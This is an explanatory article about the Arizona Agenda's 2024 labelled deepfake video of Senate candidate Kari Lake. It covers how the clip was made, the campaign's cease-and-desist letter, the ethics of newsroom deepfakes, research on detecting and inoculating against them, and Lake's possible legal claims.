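# The Arizona Agenda's 2024 deepfake video of Kari Lake

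## How the video was made and what happened after it was published

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. On 22 March 2024, seven months before the American elections, the Arizona Agenda, a newsletter about Arizona politics, published a deepfake of Kari Lake, who was running for the US Senate as a Republican. The fake Lake recommended the newsletter and then told viewers that she was not real. The staff meant it to show how convincing such videos had become. They appear not to have sought Lake's consent, according to *Incident 658* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. A lawyer for her campaign demanded the same day that they take the videos down, and they refused. The short dispute bears on whether journalists should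 make deepfakes, even labelled ones, and on what legal recourse politicians have when someone copies their face and voice.

Hank Stephenson, a longtime journalist, co-founded the Arizona Agenda in 2021. It comes out daily and explains the state's politics in an irreverent tone. The Arizona Agenda's *We're Listening* (2024) reports that it had more than 10,000 readers in early 2024. Lake was one of its regular targets.

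Lake had anchored the news at a Phoenix television station for more than two decades before she went into politics in 2021. She ran for governor the next year, lost to the Democrat Katie Hobbs by about 17,000 votes and never accepted the result. She was still challenging it in court when she entered the Senate race in October 2023, with Donald Trump's backing.

### The article and its clips

The Arizona Agenda's Friday edition carried the headline "Kari Lake does us a solid" (slang for a favour). In the opening paragraphs, the staff falsely claimed that, to their great surprise, Lake had offered to film a testimonial about how much she liked the newsletter, and that they had decided to go along with it. The only hint that this was a joke was its implausibility, since the same paragraphs described Lake as a frequent subject of the newsletter's derision. A video followed, with a request that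 readers watch it before reading on.

In the video, as quoted in The Hill's *Arizona newsletter makes Kari Lake deepfake*, the fake Lake introduces herself and urges people to subscribe for "hard-hitting, real news". In the same sentence she promises a preview of the AI that viewers will meet in the next election, "like this video, which is an AI deepfake". Accounts differ on when this disclosure comes. *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy* (Waldman, 2024) places it halfway through a minute-long video. In the wording The Hill printed, it comes some 35 words in, or around fifteen seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. Either way, a person who scrolled on after five or ten seconds heard only a candidate's apparent endorsement.

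The fake Lake then asks viewers whether they had realised the video was a deepfake. She says the technology will get a lot better over the next six months, and that by November they will hardly be able to tell AI from reality.

Below the video, Stephenson asked readers whether they had realised it was fake during the set-up, before the fake Lake told them, or only some moments after. He wrote that most of the people who had seen the clip in advance needed a second for their brains to catch up even after she told them. This is anecdotal, since he gave no count, but it fits his own reaction. He had expected something too crude to trick anyone, but it fooled him at first, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes.

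The article then explained why the staff had made the video. They took the idea from a training exercise in which Arizona's top elections official used deepfakes of himself to prepare election staff. The fake Lake returned to help explain how the staff had made her; the Post's reporters counted three clips in all. Stephenson gave readers one visual clue, the mismatch between mouth and sound, but most of his advice was not about how a video looks. He told them to ask whether a video fitted what they already knew about the person, to pause before getting outraged or posting, and to check with a news source they trusted. He said anyone who knew Lake or the newsletter should have doubted the testimonial from the start. But many readers would be too angry to question a video of a fake Lake calling on supporters to storm the Capitol.

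Stephenson also warned that the visual clue would not last. OpenAI had recently shown Sora, a tool that generates video from a written description, and he expected less careful companies to follow with tools that needed neither an actor nor a set. He thought the next generation of fakes would arrive before the November election.

### The technique and its flaws

Stephenson said the clips combined simple face-swap technology with audio cloning and lip-syncing. He did not name any products, but different tools of the same kind work in much the same way.

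Voice cloning generates new speech in a real person's voice from recordings of that voice. A model trained on many speakers extracts the voice's distinctive features from the recordings, such as pitch, timbre, accent and pacing. It can then produce sentences the person never spoke, usually from a typed script. Lip-syncing software combines the new soundtrack with existing footage of someone talking. It determines what shape the mouth should have in each frame and redraws the lips and the skin around them, leaving most of the picture unchanged. Face-swapping software replaces the whole face in existing footage with another person's. It finds the face in each frame, estimates its angle, expression and lighting, generates the other person's face to match, and blends the edges.

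Together, the tools turn a script into a voice track and then alter the picture to match it. Despite Stephenson's label, it is unclear how much face swapping the Lake clips contain, and most of the visual manipulation was probably lip-syncing. He attributed the clips' main flaw to Lake sometimes making one sound "in real life" while the script had her making another, which describes footage of Lake herself with her mouth altered. In a classic face swap, a lookalike actor performs and software lays Lake's face over the actor's. His article describes this as something an unscrupulous campaign or company with an actual budget would do.

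Lake suited the method unusually well because she filmed a lot of what Stephenson called "dead stare monologues", in which she talked straight into the camera with little movement. When the head stays still, the software redraws the mouth from the same angle in every frame. When the head turns, the shape of the lips and the light on the skin change, part of the mouth may disappear, and errors start to show. Long monologues also supply plenty of clear speech for a voice clone. Few private citizens have this much footage of themselves, but most politicians do, and a former news anchor like Lake has more than most. Stephenson wrote that without those monologues, the staff could have strung together several shorter clips, which are easier to make convincing anyway.

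The staff brainstormed for about a week, and then a friend whom Stephenson described as a talented software engineer spent an hour or two making the clips with cheap, off-the-shelf tools. The engineer also wrote the fake Lake's lines, according to Stars and Stripes. The time estimates come from the newsletter, which wanted to show how easy the process was. Its claim that "any idiot with a computer" could now do the same is somewhat exaggerated, since a skilled engineer made the clips. But the warning still holds, because any campaign can find a skilled engineer for an afternoon.

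The audio was more convincing than the picture. Stephenson called the voice "pretty dead-on" and ranked cloned audio among the hardest fakes to spot. In GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who specialises in digital forgery, struggles to tell his own recorded voice from an AI copy.

The deepfake was unconvincing around the mouth. A speaker rounds the lips and lowers the jaw for an "oh" sound, but stretches the lips and lifts the cheeks for an "ee." When Lake was saying "oh" in the original footage and the script needed "ee," the software could redraw her lips, but the rest of her face still matched the "oh." Stephenson noted that better lip-syncing would not have fixed this mismatch, which he considered one of the easiest ways to identify a deepfake at the time.

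Stephenson wrote that someone who watched the fake Lake for a full minute could still tell, but that a five-second soundbite was harder to catch while scrolling. Part of the reason is that a longer clip has more chances to show a glitch. If, for illustration, a visible slip appeared at random once every ten seconds on average, a five-second clip would contain at least one about 40% of the time, and a one-minute clip almost always would. A long clip also gives the viewer time to become suspicious and start looking at the mouth. Waldman remarked that the glitches were less noticeable on a phone. The full-length video was therefore an easier example to learn from than the shorter fakes readers were likely to see during the campaign.

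### Who could tell

Farid thought the clips were useful as public service announcements and reported that his tools easily classified the video as fake. The detection company Deep Media analyzed the sound and picture of a YouTube copy and reported "96% confidence of fake" in its *Deepfake Detection Report* (2024), three days after the video was published.

Neither result is much evidence of how good the detectors are. Farid and Deep Media both already knew the video was fake, because the fake Lake says so. The 96% is a program's score for a single file, not the share of files the program gets right, and Deep Media gave no score for a genuine video of Lake for comparison. A program that called every video fake would have passed the same test. The two results do show that this fake was not good enough to get past the tools of early 2024. In a later version of its report, Deep Media replaced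 the percentage with "significant evidence" and rated the video's potential to spread as only medium, reasoning that the fake Lake admits she is fake.

For people without such tools, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offered some clues in AZFamily's *Deepfake video of Kari Lake highlights potential problem in election season* (2024). Backgrounds in AI video are sometimes inconsistent from one moment to the next, and he thought this was why so many fakes, including the Lake video, have blurred backgrounds. Knowing a person's mannerisms also helps. But he thought telling real from fake might become nearly impossible within a year or two, and he was already telling people that they could no longer trust their own eyes and ears. He expected voters to need a third party, perhaps the news media, to vouch for what they saw.

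A handful of paying readers cancelled their subscriptions after Friday's edition. Stephenson suspected that they had believed Lake's endorsement was real and left in disgust. He may be right, but he was guessing, and the cancellations are weak evidence that the video fooled anyone. Stars and Stripes did not quote any of these readers, who might equally have understood the stunt and disliked it, and a newsletter with thousands of subscribers loses a few in any ordinary week.

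Even if Stephenson guessed correctly, the deepfake may not have been what fooled the subscribers who cancelled. The headline and opening paragraphs stated that Lake had recorded a testimonial, and the correction came only in the video and the text below it. A subscriber who skimmed the top of the email and never played the video could have cancelled because of the false written claim alone.

### From the letter to the reply

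The staff had called a few lawyers before they published, and they expected trouble. They had set a betting line of 1 p.m. for the arrival of Lake's response. Her letter arrived at around noon on Friday, less than six hours after the article appeared, according to the Arizona Agenda's *The Free Agenda*.

Lake's lawyer, Derek Ross, sent the newsletter a cease-and-desist letter, which demands an end to some conduct and threatens legal action. Such a letter is not a court order, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Ross accused the newsletter of using Lake's name, image and likeness without her consent to generate business. He demanded that it remove the videos from every platform at once and publish nothing similar. If it did not comply within 24 hours of receiving the letter, the campaign would "pursue all available legal remedies". The fullest extracts from the letter are in MEAWW's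 *'They have no case'* (2024). MEAWW is an entertainment site and not a strong source, but its text matches the passages that The Hill and Stars and Stripes printed.

The newsletter announced on X that it was consulting its attorney. By Saturday the videos had drawn tens of thousands of views. As of that afternoon, Stephenson still had no plan to remove them, although the 24-hour deadline had just passed if the letter arrived at noon. He called the videos good learning devices and told The Hill that readers had sent him "a ton of texts, emails and comments" in thanks. Lake's campaign answered The Hill's request for comment with a copy of the letter, and a spokesperson declined to comment to the Post on Saturday.

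After the weekend, the Arizona Agenda responded publicly under the headline "Come at us, Kari". The staff wrote that the response would come best from Lake herself, and they posted a video of her. The clip was genuine, but Friday's edition had primed readers to think it was fake. Having tricked readers a second time, the staff advised them in a footnote to be very skeptical when politicians start claiming that videos are deepfakes.

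Only paying subscribers could read the full written reply to Ross, but Arizona Agenda (2024) quoted a small part of it in a review of the year that December. "The videos stay," the staff had written, and they would oblige Lake if she wished to extend her "unblemished record of losing in court", a reference to her failed lawsuits over the 2022 election. The quoted part contains no legal argument; any that the staff made was in the subscriber-only part.

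Lake does not seem to have taken up the dare to sue. Web searches have found no lawsuit by her or her campaign over the videos. In August 2024 the staff wrote in the Arizona Agenda's *The season three recap* only that they "got threatened with a lawsuit", and the December review also mentions only a threat. Ruling out an unreported suit would require a search of court records, but the newsletter would very likely have reported being sued, since it had put the lawyer's letter in a headline within days. Lake won the Republican nomination that summer and lost the Senate election in November to the Democrat Ruben Gallego by 2.4 percentage points.

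The Arizona Agenda is still publishing. It ran a separate newsletter on AI until the spring of 2026, when the staff ended it to focus on election season (Prendergast, 2026, *An AI newsletter for our time*). The original article was still on the Agenda's website in April 2026, two years after Ross's deadline, but the clips embedded in it may no longer play.

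## Whether a newsroom should have made it

The staff knew before they published that the idea was questionable. Stephenson admitted in the Arizona Agenda article that news organisations generally try to avoid such fakes. People who heard about the project beforehand kept paraphrasing a famous line from *Jurassic Park*, presumably the one about scientists who never asked whether they should.

Stephenson answered that voters would have to sort through political deepfakes whatever a small newsletter did, so it was better to show them one first in a "contained environment". "We took great care to do this responsibly," he told The Hill. The video's humor was meant to keep the deception brief. The fake Lake's praise for the newsletter was implausible, and she soon admitted she was a deepfake.

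Most outsiders who commented in the press agreed with him. Stan Barnes, a political consultant, told AZFamily that the newsletter "did everyone a favor", because voters were not ready for what was coming. Michael Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, used the video to argue that Congress should require labels on campaign advertisements that make substantial use of generative AI. He was not neutral, since his organisation had helped run the training exercise that gave the staff their idea. His argument also doesn't depend on whether the newsletter was right to make the video, because a malicious deepfake would have illustrated the danger just as well.

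### Consent

Lake's campaign made the simplest objection, that the newsletter had used her face and voice to drum up business without asking her. Whether or not that was legal, the staff made it worse by scripting Lake to promote a publication that regularly mocked her.

The staff could reply that Lake would never have agreed and that a Senate candidate has to put up with satire, though they don't seem to have said so publicly. That reply justifies mocking her, but it doesn't show that a lesson about deepfakes had to use her face.

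The exercise that inspired the staff had avoided this problem. In December 2023 Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state and top elections official, appeared to open a training session for election officers with brief remarks and a slide presentation. CyberScoop's *Training days* reports that AI had generated the remarks, and that the organisers had to prompt the audience hard before people realised it. Like the newsletter, Fontes fooled his audience, but he used his own face, in a closed room, with people there to explain. Waldman wrote that the likeness was so unnerving that the recording was quickly locked away.

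Some of the other fakes in that session were much nastier than anything the fake Lake said. One video showed an official from an election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage, and an image showed Michael Moore, the security chief in Fontes's office, planting a bomb at a ballot printer. Such material was tolerable because the audience was small and got an immediate explanation. A newsletter that posts its video on the open internet loses both safeguards once people start to share it.

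How much a labelled fake can hurt its subject depends on the script. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional local official who admits to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 275 Americans rated his guilt on a scale from −3 to +3. Ratings averaged 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 when a notice beforehand identified the video as a deepfake. Viewers who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession averaged −0.29, so the warning removed roughly 60% of the video's influence. These viewers knew nothing else about the official, and some may have treated the video as evidence because the task seemed to call for it. The Agenda's readers knew a great deal about Lake. Being left with the impression that she liked a newsletter would have done her little damage,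 but an impression that she had taken a bribe might have lost her votes.

The AI Incident Database entry is harsher, listing Lake, the general public, democratic integrity and journalistic integrity as allegedly harmed by the newsletter and Stephenson. The entry is based on three press reports, in which only Lake's campaign complains of harm and two of the experts quoted welcome the video. The listing shows that the database's editors thought the episode belonged in their catalogue, but it is not a finding that anyone was harmed.

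Seven weeks after the Lake video, at an exercise that Fontes held for journalists, Siddharth Hiregowdara of the organisation CivAI used AI to invent a story of fraud about Stephenson and put him in an orange jumpsuit, under a New York Times watermark. Hiregowdara needed only a few prompts and Stephenson's public LinkedIn page, according to News From The States' *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery*. Stephenson could have done something similar to himself in March. There was a good reason to pick a famous face, since a fake of a newsletter writer would have startled fewer people than a fake of Lake. But Fontes was also well known in Arizona politics, and he had already shown that he was willing to let his face be used.

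### A copy without the reveal

Anyone can cut a video so that it ends before the part that explains it. In India in 2018, someone did this to a Pakistani public education film about child abduction. The original shows men on a motorbike snatching a child, then one of the actors holding up a sign telling viewers to look after their children. Without the sign, the clip passed for footage of a real kidnapping. It spread on WhatsApp and set off eight weeks of mob violence that killed at least nine people.

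Nobody seems to have raised this objection against the Lake video at the time, and the press coverage doesn't mention a shortened copy. The script also limited the danger, because before the reveal the fake Lake only recommends a newsletter.

In an experiment published in 2020, researchers in Britain tested the effect of cutting a video of this kind. They used a 2018 deepfake by BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele, in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before a split screen reveals Peele doing the voice. Each of 2,005 adults saw one of three versions: four seconds containing just the insult, 26 seconds ending with the insult, or the full 70 seconds with the reveal. The researchers then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

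| Version | Yes | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The differences in the "yes" column are small enough to be due to chance. Cutting the reveal made more people unsure but didn't deceive more people. Unsure viewers also trusted news on social media a little less, but the resulting drop was about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, which is negligible for a single video.

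About one in six people who watched the whole explanation still gave the answer that the fake suggested, so the result supports the newsletter less than it appears to. Some of them may have believed it already, or assumed that Obama had said it in private. The researchers could not tell, because they had no comparison group that watched no video. Of the videos tested in this way, the Obama video is the most similar to the Lake video, since both show a familiar politician talking to the camera and reveal the trick partway through. One difference is that Peele appears in person to explain the trick, while the fake Lake reveals it herself.

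A label that stays on screen throughout would still appear in most clips cut from the video. Fontes's office used one when it showed his deepfake to the press, which Scripps News described as large text in the upper right-hand corner that read "AI-generated for educational purposes only". Such a label would have spoiled the surprise, and the newsletter wanted readers to feel fooled for a moment. It could have kept the unlabelled version for its own article and put a permanent label on every copy it posted elsewhere.

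### The forecast for November

Political fakes were already circulating by March 2024. The Arizona Agenda article listed three examples, none of them a video: images of Trump with Black supporters, an audio message in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats to stay home, and images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government health adviser. The fake Lake made the bolder claim that by November viewers would hardly be able to tell AI from reality.

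It was right about the direction but probably early, because a voter who looked hard at a fake like the Lake video in November 2024 still had a decent chance of catching it. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 56 studies that found people identified fakes at close to chance, but such averages hide big differences between tools. In the paper's own experiment, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips, the same length as the soundbites that worried Stephenson. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in one collection of face swaps and talking heads and 69.8% in another. For lip-syncing, probably the main technique in the Lake clips, they caught 82.6% of fakes made with a tool called Diff2Lip and 45.3% of those made with the newer LatentSync.

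By 2026 the fake Lake's prediction looked much more accurate. Shykula and colleagues also tested clips of people speaking in public that seven recent video generators had produced, mostly from written descriptions alone. The volunteers flagged 52.6% of these clips as fake, along with 24% of the genuine ones. People who could see no difference would have flagged both at about the same rate, so the researchers overstate the failure when they call the result barely above chance. But the volunteers flagged only 25.2% of the clips made with one setting of LTX 2.3, a free generator that animates a single still picture, and for those clips the prediction has come true.

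Other experiments from 2026 give similar figures. In *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people judged 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, twenty reviewers recognised 60.3% of the generated videos but only 40.7% of those from the generator Seedance 2.0. None of these tests quite matches the Lake video, because the Agenda's readers could hear her, knew how she talked and had reason to doubt that she would ever recommend the publication.

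People can fail to spot a deepfake without being swayed by it more than by an ordinary lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Headlines and audio recordings with the same content were just as convincing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* describes the debate about generative AI and elections as skewed, and suggests that self-serving claims by experts and the competition for attention are among the reasons. The Arizona Agenda sells subscriptions, so it has some stake in that competition too.

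The weaker claim, that voters would have to deal with political deepfakes, has held up. The need for the lesson became greater after the 2024 election, which the staff were preparing readers for. In the 2026 campaign, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, in which he appears to read his old social media posts aloud. The American Prospect (2026) noted that the "AI Generated" label was tiny and in a bottom corner.

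### Preparation and suspicion

Psychologists call the newsletter's method inoculation, which means showing people a weakened or labelled example of deception so that they resist the real thing later. *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* comes closest to what Stephenson did. In its experiment with 297 participants, one group watched a video that warned them about deepfakes, showed them weakened examples and analysed those examples. This group then identified deepfakes more accurately than a control group, by 0.625 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.32, and an estimate should not normally fall at the very edge of its interval.

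Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) found in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* that inoculation made political deepfakes less credible and made people more eager to look for more information. Zhang reports in *'Inoculation' helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* that both written information and interactive games helped. In the experiment, however, people who saw a deepfake that went against their own views agreed more with its false message.

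Even if the lesson works, the effect of one edition in March may not last until the election in November. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 people, in which reminders made inoculation against misinformation last longer.

Hany Farid, the digital forgery expert, supported the video and thought the staff had made it carefully, but he worried about a different risk. In a story carried by Stars and Stripes, he said readers should not learn to treat everything that "doesn't conform to their worldview as fake". He gave the example of a deepfake of Paris under attack, which Ukraine promoted early in Russia's invasion to make foreign leaders feel as much urgency as they would if the Eiffel Tower were the target. Farid said the message was potent but gave Russia an opening. When later videos from Ukraine showed evidence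 of war crimes, Russia baselessly claimed that they were fake too.

The Agenda depends on people believing the footage it publishes. If it ever posted a genuine, damaging clip of Lake, her campaign could respond that the newsletter had faked a video of her before.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, give the best evidence that warnings can backfire. In their first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some in each group also saw a short written warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw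 the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people who saw the genuine recording, so it made viewers more suspicious without helping them tell real from fake.

The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The warning also changed what people believed about his record, cutting the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

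Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested only an alarming warning shown directly above a video, and that training might do better. Stephenson's article gave some training, as practical advice, but it was also alarming. He called the new age "terrifying", asked how readers could know what was real when they couldn't tell what was fake, and ended by reminding them that not everything on the internet is real. That reminder is close to the warning that made people doubt Romney.

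A better-designed lesson can apparently avoid the problem. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave participants one of five short lessons, including a list of typical errors and a plain explanation of how AI makes images. The lessons improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. The study used still images, however. Errors such as merged fingers also disappear as the tools improve, as does the mismatched mouth that Stephenson pointed out. His advice to ask whether a video fits what you know about the person should stay useful for longer.

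Plain labels also seem to help people tell real statements from fake ones, while making them slightly more suspicious. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, participants who watched labelled real and fake videos of Biden later identified 93.8% of the deepfake statements correctly but only 84.2% of the genuine ones. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Lake video had either effect on the Agenda's readers.

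Farid fears what is known as the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake once the public knows that fakes exist. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then read a response in which the politician called the story fake. This claim won back more support than silence or an apology when participants had read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen it on video.

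That was reassuring about video evidence at the time. But the paper came out a month before the Lake deepfake, and voters who have since seen many convincing fakes may accept the excuse more readily. The participants also hadn't first watched an educational deepfake of the politician in question, as the newsletter's readers had. The staff seem to have understood the danger, since their follow-up warned readers about politicians who dismiss real footage as deepfakes.

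## Lake's legal claim against the newsletter

Arizona did not pass its deepfake statutes until May 2024, so Derek Ross had to rely on older law in his letter of 22 March. He complained that the newsletter had used Lake's likeness "in order to generate commercial business", as quoted by The Hill. That complaint rests on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image and likeness.

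In a longer extract printed by MEAWW, he added that the newsletter apparently meant to mislead the public into thinking Lake endorsed it or was associated with it, which lawyers call false endorsement.

Ross did not allege defamation in any of the published passages, and such a claim would have fit the facts poorly. In *Stephen Richer v. Kari Lake, et al*, a defamation suit against Lake, Judge Adleman (2023) listed what a defamation claim requires in Arizona. Among other things, the statement must harm the person's reputation, and people must reasonably take it as fact. A false report that Lake enjoyed a local newsletter would have done little to harm her reputation.

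Since no lawsuit is known, one can only reconstruct the two sides' best arguments from earlier rulings.

### The case for Lake

Ross also reminded the editors that Arizona law prohibits the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name or likeness. That is broadly true, but the state's publicity statutes cover only soldiers, according to Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide, so everyone else depends on law made by judges.

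The main precedent is *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, a case about two online essays a woman had written about her elderly mother. After the mother died, her estate claimed that the essays violated the mother's right of publicity. Johnsen (2014) ruled for the Arizona Court of Appeals that the right exists and is not limited to celebrities. She took her definition from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, a person is liable for using someone's name, likeness or other signs of identity without consent "for purposes of trade", which includes advertising one's own goods or services.

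Lake could show most of this easily. The newsletter used her name, face and voice, apparently without asking. Her argument about advertising would be stronger than the estate's in the Arizona case, because the sales pitch was in the video itself, where the fake Lake asked people to subscribe right after introducing herself. The estate pointed out that the daughter's website promoted her book about her dog, but Johnsen answered that neither essay concerned the book.

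The right of publicity also does not require proof that anyone was deceived, so the quick admission that the video was a deepfake would not automatically defeat this part of the claim. The newsletter would have to argue that the admission made the video something other than an advertisement.

A draft jury instruction from the State Bar of Arizona (2023) would help Lake even more. Under it, jurors would decide whether the defendant used the plaintiff's name or likeness, whether the plaintiff consented, and whether the use caused damage. They would not have to decide whether the use was for purposes of trade. But a draft instruction cannot override the Court of Appeals, and a judge would still have to consider the newsletter's free-speech defence.

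The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, covers false endorsement. It forbids using a name or a misleading description in connection with a product or service if doing so is likely to confuse people about whether someone else approves of that product or service. When a celebrity sues, federal judges in the western states treat the celebrity's identity much like a trademark. They consider how well the audience knows the person, how close the likeness is, what the advertiser intended, and whether anyone was actually confused.

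Lake was famous in Arizona and the likeness was good. The staff wanted to fool viewers, if only for a moment. Stars and Stripes printed Stephenson's guess about the cancelled subscriptions, which Lake's lawyers could also have cited as evidence of confusion.

Lake's best precedent comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona. *Cher v. Forum International, Ltd* (Goodwin, 1982) upheld about $269,000 in damages against Forum, a magazine that had bought an interview the singer Cher gave for another magazine, Us, which dropped it at her request. Forum was free to print the interview and put her on the cover. But its subscription advertisements claimed that Cher told Forum things she "would never tell Us" and invited people to "join Cher" and its other readers.

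Goodwin accepted that a news outlet may use a public figure's name and picture truthfully to promote its coverage, but not to claim falsely that the person endorses it. He found enough evidence that the advertising staff knew their claims were false or didn't care. In the same opinion he rejected Cher's claim against Star, a tabloid that had merely promoted its version of the interview on its cover as an exclusive.

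The Arizona Agenda went further than Forum in one respect, because Lake had not spoken any of the testimonial, whereas Cher had given the interview. The staff also wrote above the video that Lake had offered to film it, which they knew was false. But the newsletter told its readers the truth almost immediately, and Forum never did.

Goodwin applied California law and the First Amendment, and he expressly left the Lanham Act question undecided. His reading of the First Amendment would bind a federal trial judge in Arizona, but a state judge could disagree with it.

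### The case for the newsletter

The newsletter's answer starts with the outcome of the Arizona precedent, in which the daughter won. Johnsen held that "purposes of trade" does not ordinarily include news reporting, commentary, entertainment or fiction, or advertising incidental to them. The estate objected that the daughter had published for financial gain, and Johnsen replied that news organisations and novelists do so too.

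On this view, the video was commentary in the form of an advertisement. The staff needed a fake endorsement to show readers what one would look like. The same sentence contains the request to subscribe, the disclosure that the video is an AI deepfake, and the newsletter's reason for making it. The rest of the clip and nearly all of the article are about deepfakes, a matter of public concern in an election year. Lake was a candidate in that election, and judges give speech about candidates especially strong protection.

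The newsletter could also cite a California ruling, *Montana v. San Jose Mercury News, Inc* (Cottle, 1995). The San Jose Mercury News had reprinted three of its pages about the San Francisco 49ers' Super Bowl victories as posters, selling some for $5 and giving the rest away. Joe Montana, the team's quarterback, sued over the use of his name and likeness. He lost because the posters reported news and because a newspaper has a constitutional right to promote itself by reproducing its own protected coverage. Cottle drew on an older New York case, in which a comedian who ran a mock campaign for president failed to stop the sale of a poster of himself as a candidate. Lake's campaign was real, so the public interest in her is stronger.

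The ruling is of limited help to the newsletter because the facts differ. The posters were exact copies of pages about things Montana had really done and did not suggest that he endorsed the paper, whereas the Agenda invented an event and had a fake Lake recommend the newsletter. The ruling would clearly protect a later advertisement that showed the Agenda's article about deepfakes, but it may not protect the fake testimonial inside the article. Arizona judges also do not have to follow the ruling.

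If Lake sued under the Lanham Act, the newsletter could invoke a test that federal courts have applied to films, books and other expressive works since 1989. Under that test, the person named in a work usually loses unless the use of their name or likeness has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about who is behind it. Lake's face was relevant to a video about deepfakes of politicians. Whether the video explicitly misled anyone depends on how much of it a judge considers, because it asks viewers to subscribe in an imitation of her voice but also admits that it is fake. The Supreme Court narrowed the test in 2023 for companies that use someone else's trademark to brand their own goods, but the newsletter did not use Lake's name as its brand.

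The US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) appears to be a close precedent, since it also involved a fake advertisement mocking a public figure. Hustler had printed a parody of a liqueur advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact but awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award, ruling that a public figure cannot collect damages for the distress a parody causes without proving that it contains a false statement of fact, made knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth.

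That protects the newsletter's right to ridicule Lake, however much it upset her, but leaves open whether the newsletter could use her face to sell subscriptions. The justices noted in the same opinion that this standard of fault does not apply to the right of publicity, citing a case in which a television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. Unlike the parody, the Lake video is also believable at first, as the staff intended.

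The human cannonball case, Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting, doesn't help Lake much either. The station had broadcast the entire act that Zacchini performed for a living, and the Supreme Court said it would have been "a very different case" if the station had merely reported on it. The newsletter did not take any such performance from Lake.

Waldman's description of the Agenda as a nonprofit makes little difference to Lake's claim. Nonprofits and businesses can both publish protected commentary, and both can break the law by faking an endorsement to sell subscriptions. Waldman also gave no basis for the description. The staff wrote in the Arizona Agenda's *Come at us, Kari* that they use subscription revenue to keep the newsletter going, which either kind of organization could do.

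Money would have mattered more in calculating damages. The State Bar of Arizona draft lets a plaintiff recover the greater of her own economic loss and the defendant's unjust gain, plus any loss in the commercial value of her identity, the cost of repairing her reputation, and emotional distress. Arizona's appeals courts had not settled which of these apply. Lake would have had trouble proving a large loss, since Senate candidates don't normally sell endorsements to newsletters. The newsletter's gain would have been its revenue from subscriptions the video brought in, but Stephenson reported only cancellations.

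### The full clip, the cut clip and a plain advertisement

Lake would probably have lost a claim over the full clip as the newsletter published it. A judge would consider the whole video and the article around it, and an ordinary viewer who saw both would understand that she hadn't endorsed anything. Her best reply would be that Ninth Circuit judges sometimes count confusion that draws a customer's attention, even if it clears up before the customer buys anything. The article's false introduction strengthens that argument. But the newsletter corrected the confusion within seconds, and people who subscribed after watching would have known that Lake was not recommending it.

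If the clip had ended after the words "hard-hitting, real news", it would have been a false endorsement with nothing to explain it, and the legal result would have depended mainly on who cut it. If the newsletter had posted this version to attract subscribers, it would have been in much the same position as Forum, and Lake would have had a good chance of winning. A link to the full article might have helped the newsletter, but people who scrolled past without clicking would still have seen only the endorsement. If a stranger had cut the clip, Lake would have had little basis for suing the newsletter, which would not have made or published that version. The stranger might also have escaped a claim about commercial use, because someone who spreads a misleading clip to annoy Lake's supporters isn't selling anything.

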